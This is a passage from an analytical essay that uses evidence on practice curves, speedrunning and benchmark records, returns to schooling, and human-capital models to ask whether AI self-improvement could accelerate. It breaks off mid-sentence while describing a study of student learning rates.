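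Whether exponential learning implies worse prospects for self-improvement than power-law learning depends on whether there is a floor, F, on the time a task takes. Without a floor, an exponential curve would mean that every trial raises efficiency by the same percentage. This corresponds to β = 0 in the research equation, where ideas don't get harder to find. With a floor, efficiency cannot exceed 1/F on either curve, and the return to further practice eventually drops to zero. In tasks like the one with the lights, part of the floor is the time it takes a person to see a signal and move a hand. AI research must also have limits, but we can't infer them from human reaction times.

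Evans and colleagues returned to the 17 data sets with newer statistical methods, which pool information across people without averaging their curves and penalise formulas that are flexible enough to fit anything. They also allowed for a slow start:

T = F + B · (τ + 1)/(τ + e^(kN))

If the delay τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential. If τ is large, a learner gains little at first, then improves quickly and finally levels off. In a clear majority of the tasks, this delayed exponential did best. On such a curve, the gain per trial rises until about half of the removable time has gone, and only then starts to fall. Someone who saw only the first part would find increasing returns in a process that is heading for a ceiling. (The same could happen to an analyst with a short record of AI progress.)

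The shape of a curve is weak evidence of what produces it. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a random search like Crossman's, with 2,000 runs of 2,000 trials each, and counted the trials on which the search found an improvement. Improvements became rarer over time, and a power law and an exponential each accounted for more than 99 percent of the pattern. Crossman's theory could therefore still be right even if practice curves do not follow a power law.

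### Plateaus and new methods

Smooth curves of either kind leave out plateaus, where learners sometimes stop improving for a while and then start again. Psychologists noticed these in the 1890s, when Bryan and Harter studied telegraph operators. How often plateaus appear depends partly on the length of the intervals used to measure performance. Roessingh and Hilburn give the example of ten hours of telegraph training, in which five two-hour totals may show a steady rise, while 120 five-minute totals from the same operator may show dips, peaks and plateaus.

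Some plateaus come from the conditions of practice. Evans and colleagues note that they tend to disappear when learners can rest and when the instructions give them the best strategy from the beginning, as laboratory instructions usually do. Outside the laboratory, learners usually have to find the best strategy themselves. Gray and Lindstedt's *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017) treats irregular stretches as periods when a person may be inventing a new method. They reanalysed two classic studies of individuals and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps in performance. A dip makes sense if the learner has just switched from a well-practised method to a better one that still feels awkward.

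*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a simple assembly task over a long period and found that the power law was only a first approximation. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the learner's skill and their working environment, rather than to a change in the learner alone.

In one kind of experiment, a new method seems to restart the learning curve. Participants check sums such as F + 9 = O, which means that O is nine letters after F. At first they count through the letters, but after enough repetitions they remember the answer, and for some items the change is sudden. Evans and colleagues describe a pattern from a 2004 study by Rickard in which response times stay high and flat, then drop and follow an ordinary exponential from there. The earlier trials built the memory that made the switch possible, but a curve fitted to the flat part would not have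 predicted the drop.

This limits what a practice curve can show about research, which consists mostly of finding new methods. Suppose that every new method doubles efficiency and that practice within each method soon levels off. If each method takes as much effort to find as the last, efficiency grows exponentially with effort, even though the curve for each method flattens. If reaching each method takes four times as much total effort as reaching the one before, efficiency grows only as the square root of effort, and b is 0.5. The long-run return depends on how quickly new methods become harder to find, which the curve for a single method doesn't show. Laboratory studies that teach the best strategy on the first day can't measure this either, because they remove the search for new methods.

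### How much practice explains

People also differ greatly in how much they gain from practice. In 1993, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues asked violinists to estimate how long they had practised. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, a good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. The researchers concluded that differences in performance largely reflect deliberate practice, which is structured activity meant to improve performance.

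Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They calculated the share of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ, that accumulated practice could account for. They later corrected their figures, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

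| Field | Separate results | Share explained, as first published | Share explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

In the original analysis, practice explained 24 percent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Research looks more like the unpredictable activities. But the estimate for professions rests on seven results from 321 people, too few to support much of a conclusion. Practice also explained 20 percent of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, but 5 percent in studies that logged practice as it happened. If the logs are more accurate, as Macnamara and colleagues presume,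 studies that rely on memory overstate the connection between practice and performance.

According to Hambrick and colleagues, who are his opponents in this debate, Ericsson replied that 87 of the 88 studies did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. They answer that he had earlier cited several of the same studies as support, including some of his own. They also show that his definition shifted, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing performers to design it themselves. A narrow definition may well be right, but if only one of the 88 studies meets it, hardly any evidence remains that practice explains most of the difference.

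Practice can have high returns even when it explains little of the variation in skill between people. Hambrick and colleagues stress that the share of variance concerns differences between people, whereas a learning curve concerns change within one person. If everyone practised equally, practice would explain none of the differences between them, however much each had gained. In an early study by Ericsson and colleagues, a student went from remembering about 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

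People differ so much that it is hard to speak of a single human learning curve. In a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, Gobet and Campitelli found that those who became masters had needed from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice, by their own estimates. This gap need not reflect an enormous difference in talent, because small differences in efficiency become large differences in hours when a curve is flat. On a curve with Wright's exponent of 0.32, a learner who is half as efficient at every stage needs about 8.6 times as much practice to reach the same level. The comparison is only illustrative, since a chess rating is not a measure of efficiency, but it shows why the hours people need to reach expertise are a poor guide to the exponent b.

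### World records in video games

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They compete in categories, each with its own rules, and a public website lists the records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used these lists because they contain much longer series of records than machine learning does. They kept every category from the site's 100 most popular games that had at least 50 world records by October 2022, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records.

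The improvements shrink in a regular way. If n is the number of records so far, the size of the next improvement is roughly

improvement = c · n^(−s)

where size means the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one, which for small gains is close to the percentage saved. Over the first 50 records in each category, s averaged 0.93. On the fitted coefficients, the first improvement typically saves about 8 percent of the time, the tenth about 1 percent and the fiftieth about 0.2 percent.

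If s is greater than 1, all future improvements add up to a finite total and the record approaches a floor above zero. If s is 1 or less, the total has no limit and the record would eventually fall to zero, which is impossible for a real game. Estimates for individual categories cluster so close to 1 that Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether the typical game was approaching a floor.

Their forecasts come from a random-effects model, in which each category has its own c and s, and these values vary around averages shared by all categories. Estimates for a category with few records can therefore draw on data from the others. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the size of later improvements. Its average error was 0.59 percent, against 0.77 percent for a forecast that the record would never change. On a measure that gives large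 errors more weight, the two were close, at 3.20 and 3.33 percent, because no method predicted the few very large improvements.

Some series also had a break, where slow progress suddenly became fast. This looks like the sudden improvement of a learner who has found a new method, and the discovery of a new route through a game could plausibly cause it. Only a few of the 25 series had a break and none clearly had two, so Erdil and Sevilla did not try to model the breaks.

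### From games to machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla applied the same idea to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. Error rates cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so they measured improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. They fitted the power-law model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four record results, holding back the last improvement on each as a test. The average forecast error was 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 10.8 percent. The test therefore supports diminishing returns per record, but the two models' errors are too close to favor a power law over exponential decline.

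For benchmarks, s was about 0.57, well below 1. The first improvement typically reduced a 20 percent error rate to about 17 percent, and the tenth would reduce a 20 percent rate to about 19. Because the improvements shrank so slowly, Erdil and Sevilla concluded that benchmarks, as they stood in 2021, were far from their limits. They also thought most benchmarks must have some error that no system can remove, for instance from wrong answer keys, and they expected progress to slow near that point. Their model for benchmarks can't be used to date the slowdown, because it predicts the size of the next improvement and not when it will come.

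The model predicts occasional sudden jumps because individual improvements vary widely around the trend. 95 percent of them fall in a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper, estimates that about one in fifty improvements is ten times larger than recent ones. In an example from Erdil and Sevilla, the first improvement on a benchmark is one unit of log-odds, enough to cut a 20 percent error rate to about 8 percent. Another jump of that size would become less than 2 percent likely only after about 55 improvements.

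A field with many benchmarks sets many records, so even a rate of one jump in fifty improvements would produce about 31 jumps among the 1,552 improvements in the data. But a jump on one benchmark is much weaker than a jump in general capability. It may only mean that a strong team has turned to a test that others had neglected.

### Why record number is not effort

These curves are seriously flawed as evidence about returns to effort because their horizontal axis counts records, not attempts, hours or researchers. A world record is also the best result among many people, so it can improve because more people try, even if none of them learns anything.

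The rate of improvement can look very different when measured against attempts instead of records. With s close to 1, the record time falls as a power of the number of records, with an exponent of roughly 0.15, based on the fitted coefficients and averaging in the occasional large jumps. If every new record took the same number of attempts, the learning exponent b would also be about 0.15, lower than for wartime labour. If attempts are instead random draws from a fixed range of possible results, a record in the top 10 percent takes about ten attempts to beat, and one in the top 5 percent takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that, in this case, the number of attempts needed to reach each successive record grows by a factor of about 2.7. Ten more records would then take some 22,000 times as many attempts, and b would fall towards zero.

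In both games and benchmarks, the time between records stays constant or lengthens slowly, whereas random draws at a constant rate would make it grow exponentially. Either the number of attempts grew very fast, or the attempts got better as players practised and shared what they had found. Without counts of attempts, we cannot distinguish between these explanations, which imply different values of b.

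For the same reason, the lower s for benchmarks does not show that machine-learning research has better returns than speedrunning. The two values use different scales of improvement, and spending on AI research may have grown much faster between records. Erdil and Sevilla tried an equation of the same form as the research equation, with a term for the resources going into each record, but it fitted the speedrunning data poorly. Experiments that give AI agents increasing time budgets avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the effort.

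## What a year of schooling adds

Practice experiments usually follow one task for hours or weeks. Schooling takes a decade or more and covers many subjects, and economists have measured its effect on earnings in most countries. Their standard tool is the Mincer equation, named after the economist Jacob Mincer:

ln W = a + ρS + c₁X + c₂X²

Here W is a person's earnings, S is years of schooling and X is years of work experience, which researchers usually approximate as age minus schooling minus six. The two experience terms let pay rise quickly early in a career and then flatten. The coefficient ρ (rho) is the return to schooling. If ρ is 0.088, one extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 9 percent, four extra years raise them by 42 percent, and about eight extra years double them. These comparisons hold experience fixed. At age 30, someone with 16 years of schooling has four years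 less experience than someone with 12, so the gap in their pay is smaller than 42 percent.

Economists call ρ a rate of return because, in the simplest version of the model, the only cost of a year at school is the pay the student gives up. Giving up one year's pay to earn 9 percent more in every later year is like putting that money into an account that pays 9 percent interest.

Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018), in *Returns to Investment in Education*, averaged 705 estimates from 1950 to 2014 and found a return of 8.8 percent per year of schooling. Regional averages range from 5.7 percent in the Middle East and North Africa to 11.0 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Estimates for single countries vary far more, from 0.7 percent in Iraq in 2006 to 28.8 percent in Jamaica in 1989. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, report a newer average of 9.5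 percent for 165 economies.

The equation assumes that every year of schooling has the same percentage effect, which is only roughly true. According to IZA World of Labor, an online reference work in economics, the world average is 10.2 percent per year for primary school and 14.5 percent for higher education, with secondary school lowest.

### Isolating the effect of schooling

People who learn easily tend to stay at school longer, and they might have earned more even without the extra years. Reforms of compulsory schooling help researchers separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability. Between 1955 and 1972, different areas of Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times. The timing was essentially random, as Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) explain in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, so researchers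 can compare pupils who had to stay with pupils elsewhere who could leave.

Suppose such a reform lengthens average schooling by half a year and raises average earnings by 4 percent. If the reform affects earnings only through schooling, a full year of schooling raises earnings by about 8 percent. This estimate applies to people who stayed in school because of the law, not necessarily to those who would have stayed anyway.

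In *Education and Earnings in Europe*, Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026) applied this method to 12 European reforms. The laws added 2.3 years of compulsory schooling on average, but pupils stayed only 1.4 years longer. Each extra year raised earnings by 5 to 9 percent. Four of the reforms produced no statistically significant gain, but these had lengthened schooling by only half a year on average, which makes any effect hard to detect. Other researchers found no gain from a German reform that affected men born between 1930 and 1950.

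Natural experiments like these usually give higher returns than simple comparisons, whereas they should give lower ones if ability inflated the simple comparisons. Across the 182 pairs of estimates that Patrinos and Psacharopoulos collected, the average return is 7.0 percent for simple comparisons and 9.7 percent for natural experiments. An update with 191 estimates (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2026) puts the causal return at about 10 percent. They suggest that natural experiments give higher returns because reforms mostly affect people with little schooling, for whom another year pays especially well. People also misreport their schooling in surveys, which weakens its measured link with pay in the simple comparisons.

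Another possibility is that researchers and journals are reluctant to publish low estimates. Clark and Nielsen (*The returns to education*, 2026) collected 79 estimates from changes to compulsory schooling, with an average return of 8.2 percent. Sampling error should produce some negative estimates even if schooling never lowers pay, but Clark and Nielsen found fewer than they expected. After correcting for the studies they believe are missing, they estimate that the true return is between 0 and 3 percent.

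Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education: A Comment*, reanalysed their data with the usual corrections for publication bias and found a return of 5 to 6 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from how to weight the studies. A regression that counts every study equally gives about 3 percent, while the same regression with more weight on precise studies gives 6.5 percent. The weighting matters because returns differ greatly between reforms and the weighted average relies heavily on a few very precise studies. A return near zero still looks unlikely, since one of Crawfurd's models gives 1.4 percent even if favourable results are 200 times as likely as others to be published.

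### Skill or signal

A reform can show that schooling raises pay without showing that it raises skill. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how this could happen, using his signalling model. Suppose that able workers produce goods worth 150 a year and others produce 100, but employers can't tell them apart. Suppose also that a degree teaches nothing useful, and that the effort of getting one, spread over a career, is equivalent to losing 30 a year for an able student and 60 for a less able one. If employers pay graduates 150 and everyone else 100, the degree is worthwhile only for the able students. Graduates then earn 50 percent more, although nobody has become more productive.

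In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that signalling accounts for most of the return to schooling. Part of the evidence is that the last year of a degree tends to raise pay much more than the years before it, though students presumably don't learn several times as much in that year. But students who drop out may differ from those who finish in ways that affect their work, so some jump in pay at graduation could appear even if pay matched skill exactly.

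Those who argue that schooling builds skill cite cases that separate the certificate from the learning. IZA World of Labor describes a comparison of students who barely passed their high-school exit exams with students who barely failed. The two groups had presumably learned about the same amount, and the diploma made little difference to their earnings. In another study, a university reduced the coursework for its degrees without any change in the quality of its students, and graduates' wages fell significantly. The exam study is evidence against the diploma itself acting as a signal, but employers may also treat years of attendance as a signal. The university study shows that course content matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the return to schooling comes from that content.

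Psacharopoulos and Patrinos add that the pay gap between more and less educated workers widens over their careers. They argue that if education were only a signal, it should lose its value once employers have seen people work. This reply seems weak against Spence's model, in which education accurately signals productivity. Graduates in that model are more productive, so employers who observe them have no reason to cut their pay.

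Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used Norway's compulsory schooling laws to estimate how much of the return to schooling comes from signalling. An extra year of school raises pay only through skill if the employer knows the law required it, but through both skill and signalling if the employer doesn't know and takes the year as a sign of ability. Aryal and colleagues assume that employers in central municipalities knew about the change in the law and those elsewhere did not. They estimate a return of 7.9 percent, with 70 percent of it from higher productivity and 30 percent from signalling.

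This estimate depends on what employers knew, but it is more informative than a test that can only reject pure signalling. It implies that a year of school raises productivity by about 5.5 percent, so pay overstates the gain in skill by more than 40 percent. If the same proportions held for Crawfurd's 5 to 6 percent, a year would raise productivity by about 4 percent, and doubling productivity would take about 18 years of schooling instead of eight.

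### What ability tests show

Test scores measure ability without relying on employers' judgments. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people and converted them all to the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Study design | Who is compared | Average age at test | IQ points per year of education |
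|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier intelligence | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People who did and did not have to stay at school longer | 48 | 2.1 |
| School-age cutoff | Children of similar age in adjacent school years | 10 | 5.2 |

The lowest figure may still be too high. Early test scores contain measurement error, so two children who both score 110 may differ in true ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university. The resulting difference in their later scores looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* develops this criticism and examines whether higher education raises intelligence at all.

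The cutoff studies use the fact that a child born just before the cutoff date starts school a year earlier than one born just after it. To subtract the effect of age, researchers assume that the age trend within one school year continues into the next. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

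The policy-change figure of about two points is probably the best guide to a lasting effect, although it applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left school early. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling instead of a policy change, and finds a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, per year of schooling.

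In the studies that control for earlier intelligence, a year of education adds about 2.2 IQ points to scores at age 18 but only 0.5 to scores at age 83. The policy-change studies show no significant decline with age. By contrast, the gains from targeted programmes such as preschool tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling may lead people into more complex jobs, which help to maintain their abilities.

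It is less clear whether these gains are in general ability, the common factor behind performance on many tests, or in specific skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle this, because most of the studies they combined looked at separate tests. In the cutoff studies, schooling added 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary compared the two explanations in people who had taken tests in childhood and again in old age, and found that education was linked directly to specific skills and not to a rise in general ability. Their finding comes from only one sample, but it is consistent with the larger gains on taught material.

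Higher scores also seem to explain only part of the productivity gain. In *The Effect of Raising School Quality on Earnings*, Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025) report that a rise of one standard deviation in test scores raises earnings by 15 percent. Two IQ points are about 0.13 standard deviations, so if the same relationship held for IQ, a two-point rise would raise earnings by about 2 percent. That is well below the 5.5 percent that Aryal and colleagues attribute to productivity. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the gain probably comes from knowledge that an IQ test doesn't measure, such as how to keep accounts or speak a second language.

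### Growth in pay and growth in ability

A constant percentage gain per year is exponential growth. If pay measured efficiency and every school year took the same effort, schooling would have no diminishing returns (β = 0 in the research equation).

The learning exponent b then rises with schooling. On logarithmic axes, the slope of pay against years of schooling is ρ × S, the return per year times the number of years. With a return of 8.8 percent, b is about 0.5 after six years of school, 1.1 after twelve and 1.4 after sixteen, so it would pass the threshold of 1 during the twelfth year.

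This result depends on counting effort in years. A later year costs more, because an older student gives up a higher wage. If effort is measured in forgone pay instead, a constant rate of return makes pay grow in a straight line with effort, and b approaches 1 from below. If effort also includes the cost of teaching, the returns diminish. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos put the return to society, which counts public spending on education, at 17.5 percent for primary school, 11.8 percent for secondary school and 10.5 percent for higher education.

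None of these exponents can go into the research equation, because pay depends on the supply of and demand for educated workers as well as on how much they learned. In Colombia, average schooling rose from less than five years in the 1960s to more than ten by 2013, while the return settled at about 10 percent. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos attribute the stability of returns to a race between education and technology, in which schools supplied more educated workers while new technology raised the demand for them. If demand had stayed the same, the return would have fallen even if pupils had learned just as much. The forty-fold gap between Iraq and Jamaica doesn't measure learning either, since Jamaican pupils surely did not learn forty times as much per year as Iraqi pupils.

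An IQ score measures where someone stands relative to other people, so a person who scores 120 is not 20 percent more capable than one who scores 100, and a gain of two points can't be converted into a percentage gain in efficiency. An average gain per year of schooling also doesn't show whether returns are diminishing. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the gain from each extra year to shrink eventually, but they knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

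### Transmitted and discovered knowledge

Pupils mostly learn things that other people have already discovered. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review of the research, the main purpose of schooling is to train specific knowledge and skills. Teachers choose the material, put it in a sensible order and correct mistakes, which spares pupils most of the search for better methods. The instructions in laboratory practice experiments do much the same.

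Suppose that a field advances in steps, each of which doubles efficiency. The first step took one year of research, the second two years, the third four and so on, so the first ten took 1,023 years. A good course might teach one step a month. A student's efficiency would then double every month for ten months, and extrapolating from that record would predict another doubling in the eleventh. But nobody has discovered the eleventh step yet, and if the pattern holds, it will take 1,024 years of research. The student's progress is evidence of how quickly people can pass on knowledge, but not of how hard the next discovery will be.

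An AI system that trains on human text is in a similar position to the student. It can learn in one training run what people took centuries to work out, but its progress during training doesn't show how fast it could go beyond them. Going further is possible, as DeepMind's Go programs showed. AlphaGo learned the board game partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules and became stronger than AlphaGo by playing against itself. In Go, however, the rules determine who has won, so a program can test a new strategy with little compute. Researchers may need an experiment that uses far more compute to find out whether a new training method works.

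AI self-improvement includes finding better ways to train the next system, which is more like improving schools than attending one. In education, the equivalent of a rise in algorithmic efficiency would be pupils reaching a fixed standard in less time as teachers adopt better methods. Researchers could calculate a learning exponent if they recorded that time, and the effort put into improving teaching, over several decades. The Israeli comparison between a year of school and a year of age uses units of time, but it measures the effect of existing teaching, not how quickly teaching improves.

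Trials of new teaching methods come closer. Clark and Nielsen cite a review of 141 randomised trials of educational programmes, in which the average gain was only 0.06 standard deviations, about a sixth of what the cutoff studies find for an ordinary year of school. This suggests improving education is much harder than delivering it. But the gain is measured in test scores, and the average doesn't account for the effort behind each programme, so this result can't be turned into a learning exponent either.

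## Whether being better makes further improvement easier

People can get better at a task without getting better at improving. A chess player who now sees at a glance what once took ten minutes to calculate may need more study than before to gain the next hundred rating points. Recursive self-improvement depends on how much work the next improvement takes. An AI system that beat its predecessor at everything except AI research would not speed up research on its successor.

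### Improvement as a separate task

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formally defines this difference. It uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and a given amount of outside information. A system with low grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work. One skill can involve several separate tasks, as in the case of chess engines. An engine can use an endgame table to look up the result of any position with few pieces, which takes little work, but building the table takes a great deal. Writing a better program for building such tables is a third task, and an engine that plays well because it has the table is no better at it.

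Sunehag calls a system's contribution to a successor "positive recursive gain" if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. His criterion for recursive self-improvement is that such gains continue from one generation to the next. He measures each improvement relative to the system that produced it. If one model cuts the training compute for some capability from 100 units to 50, the comparable next step is from 50 to 25. Going from 100 to 50 again would be easy because the method is already known.

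Accumulated work can save effort at every stage without any recursive gain. In one of Sunehag's examples, a string of ones and zeros grows by one digit at each stage, and a system reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. Starting from scratch, the system needs 1,001 steps for a string of 1,000 digits. If it has kept its last answer and its place in the string, it needs only two. The saving grows with the string, but each new stage still takes two steps.

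How this criterion relates to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on what counts as work. In the research equation with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research labour as the one before. If work means research labour, the work per doubling falls only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But a system that is twice as efficient also does twice as much research per computing operation, so the number of operations per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−1). That number falls whenever β is below 1, which is when the return to research, r, is above 1. Sunehag counts the operations of the system being evaluated, so in the simplest model his criterion and the threshold are the same.

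Progress can also speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work. Suppose an AI project can supply 100 researcher-hours and 10 million chip-hours a day, and people and machines can work in parallel without waiting for each other.

| Improvement | Researcher-hours needed | Chip-hours needed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 |
| Second | 500 | 40 million | 5 |
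| Third | 250 | 160 million | 16 |

The second improvement takes half as long as the first, even though it needs four times as much computing, because researchers were the bottleneck and AI now does half of their work. By the third improvement, chips are the bottleneck and progress slows. For this reason, Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately.

A growing supply of people, chips and shared code can speed up progress in the same way. Sunehag cites GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It recorded 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code goes into training new models. Faster progress therefore doesn't show that AI systems have become better at improving AI.

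### When skill produces skill

Practice at a single task generally fails Sunehag's criterion, because each doubling of speed takes more practice than the one before. A person's general level of skill might still make learning easier, and economists have a standard model of this possibility. Yoram Ben-Porath published it in 1967 to explain how people build up human capital, the skill and knowledge that earn them their pay. It draws on work by Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer, as Ben-Porath notes in *The Production of Human Capital over Time* (1970). In a simple form, the equation is

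dh/dt = a(s·h)^α − δh

Here h is human capital, s is the share of time a person spends learning, a is their ability to learn and δ is the rate at which skill decays. The full model also includes purchased inputs such as books and tuition. In *Notes on Ben-Porath Human Capital Model*, Heckman (2021) calls the assumption that skill and learning time matter only through their product "neutrality". Under neutrality, a person whose skill doubles learns as much in one hour as they used to learn in two.

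The exponent α determines whether skill compounds. If α is 0.5, doubling a person's skill raises the amount they learn per year by 41 percent. But decay doubles, so it eventually cancels out the learning and skill levels off. The same happens for any α below 1, though it takes longer the closer α is to 1. At exactly 1, learning and decay both rise in proportion to skill, so skill grows by a constant percentage each year. Above 1, learning rises faster than decay and growth accelerates if the person starts with enough skill. Someone who starts with too little loses skill faster than they gain it and slides back towards zero.

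This is the feedback condition from the research equation in another form. The product s·h is the effort that goes into learning, so α takes the place of λ. Skill affects learning only through this product, so β equals 1 and r = λ/β equals α. Without neutrality, α would no longer equal r, but growth would still accelerate only if the exponent on h exceeded 1.

Suppose a learner starts with one unit of skill and always spends the same share of time learning. Learning initially adds 10 percent a year and decay removes 2 percent.

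| α | Skill after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 | Levels off at 25 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 | Levels off at 3,125 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 | Grows by 8% a year |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 373 | Becomes infinite in year 56 |

The cases hardly differ after ten years, although one is heading for a ceiling and another for infinity. A learner with an α of 0.8 who began by learning 12 percent a year instead of 10 would match the runaway learner at year ten, and the two would stay within about 5 percent of each other until then. Ordinary errors in pay data could easily hide a gap of that size.

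### What estimates of α can reveal

*The Human Capital Production Function* (Gao, Keane and colleagues, 2026) shows that the data only weakly identify the parameters of the standard Ben-Porath equation. Many combinations fit almost equally well, so a precise-looking estimate of α may depend heavily on the values the analyst chose for the other parameters.

In his notes, Heckman assumes that the function that produces human capital is strictly concave, meaning that each further unit of input adds less than the last. In the simple form of the equation, this requires α to be below 1. An analyst who fits the model on that assumption can't get an estimate above 1, so a published value below 1 is weaker evidence against runaway learning than it looks.

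*The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) uses a related equation, in which a worker's next level of skill depends on their present skill and on the quality of their employer:

next skill = (employer quality)^φ · (present skill)^(1−φ)

Leaving aside a scaling factor and random shocks, the exponent on present skill is 0.85 for workers with a high-school education and 0.71 for college graduates. These exponents also reflect how much of their old skill workers keep, so they are not estimates of α, but they do describe a process without runaway growth. On a logarithmic scale, a worker who stays with one employer closes about 15 percent of the gap to that employer's level each period, or 29 percent with a college education. To keep improving, the worker has to move to a better employer.

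Even a perfectly measured α would come from people with limited working lives. In *The Ben-Porath Model and Beyond* (García and Heckman, 2023), the value of an extra unit of skill falls as retirement approaches, because the person has less time left to use it. If interest and skill decay together come to 7 percent a year, extra skill is worth about 54 percent as much with ten working years left as with forty, and about 31 percent as much with five. People would therefore invest less in learning as they age, and their earnings would flatten even if learning became no harder.

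The length of the day also has a subtler effect, because people in the model divide their time between learning and earning. They study until another hour of study is worth no more than an hour's pay. A person whose skill doubles learns more per hour but also earns more per hour. If learning needs no purchased inputs, García and Heckman's conditions imply that this person will halve their study time. The product of study time and skill, s·h, then stays the same, so they produce the same amount of new skill each year. Greater skill could have sped up their learning, but they use it to earn more instead. Someone who saw only their earnings could mistake this choice for a lack of feedback.

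The value of α also describes only how much better a single learner learns as their skill rises. An AI project that made its software more efficient could run more learners on the same chips. The human model covers gains in the quality of effort but leaves out this gain in quantity. In the simplest model of AI feedback, the quantity of research labour drives improvement.

### Skills that raise the yield of later investment

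The economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman call part of this feedback dynamic complementarity, meaning that skills acquired early in childhood make later investment more productive. A child who reads well, for example, gets more out of a science book than a child who struggles with every sentence.

Whether this happens depends on how well investment can replace skill. A common way of modelling this is a function with constant elasticity of substitution, which *Early Investment Snowballs for Low-Skill Children* (2026) uses in a more elaborate form. A simple version is

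next skill = (½ · skill^κ + ½ · investment^κ)^(1/κ)

where κ (kappa) measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. The table shows how much a child gains when investment rises from 1 to 2.

| How well investment replaces skill | Gain for a child with skill 1 | Gain for a child with skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (κ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moderately (κ close to 0) | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Poorly (κ = −1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

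If skill and investment are perfect substitutes, a child's current skill doesn't affect how much the child gains from a given investment. In the bottom row, doubling the child's skill doubles the gain from the same investment.

The model of workers and employers gives an idea of how large the effect could be in adults. With exponents of 0.85 and 0.71, doubling a worker's skill raises the gain from a given improvement in employer quality by 80 percent for those with a high-school education and by 64 percent for college graduates. This complementarity is strong but less than proportional, so a worker with twice the skill gains more in absolute terms but less as a percentage of what they already have. The multiplicative equation assumes complementarity, so the data determine only its size.

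The choice of scale matters here too. Suppose tutoring raises one child's score from 10 to 20 and another's from 20 to 40. The stronger child gained twice as many points, which looks like complementarity, but on a logarithmic scale the two gained equally. Test scores have no natural unit, so the scores alone can't show which description is right. *Early Investment Snowballs for Low-Skill Children* adds parameters for scale to its equation so that the estimated elasticities don't depend on the units. The statistical methods are also open to doubt because, as Antweiler and Freyberger (2025) point out, existing ways of estimating such models either work only in special settings or rely on approximations that often conflict with the model itself. Early skills plausibly help later learning, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

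### Different starting points, similar learning rates

If being better made learning much easier, people who start ahead should also improve faster. In *Sources of Lifetime Inequality*, Huggett, Ventura and Yaron (2011) model working lives in which people differ in both initial human capital and ability to learn. They find that differences in human capital at age 20 matter substantially more for how people fare in life than differences in learning ability do.

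Educational software allows a closer look, because it records every answer. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations from nearly 7,000 students, in 27 sets of data on mathematics, science and language courses. The courses ranged from elementary school to college. For each student and each skill, the researchers fitted a straight line:

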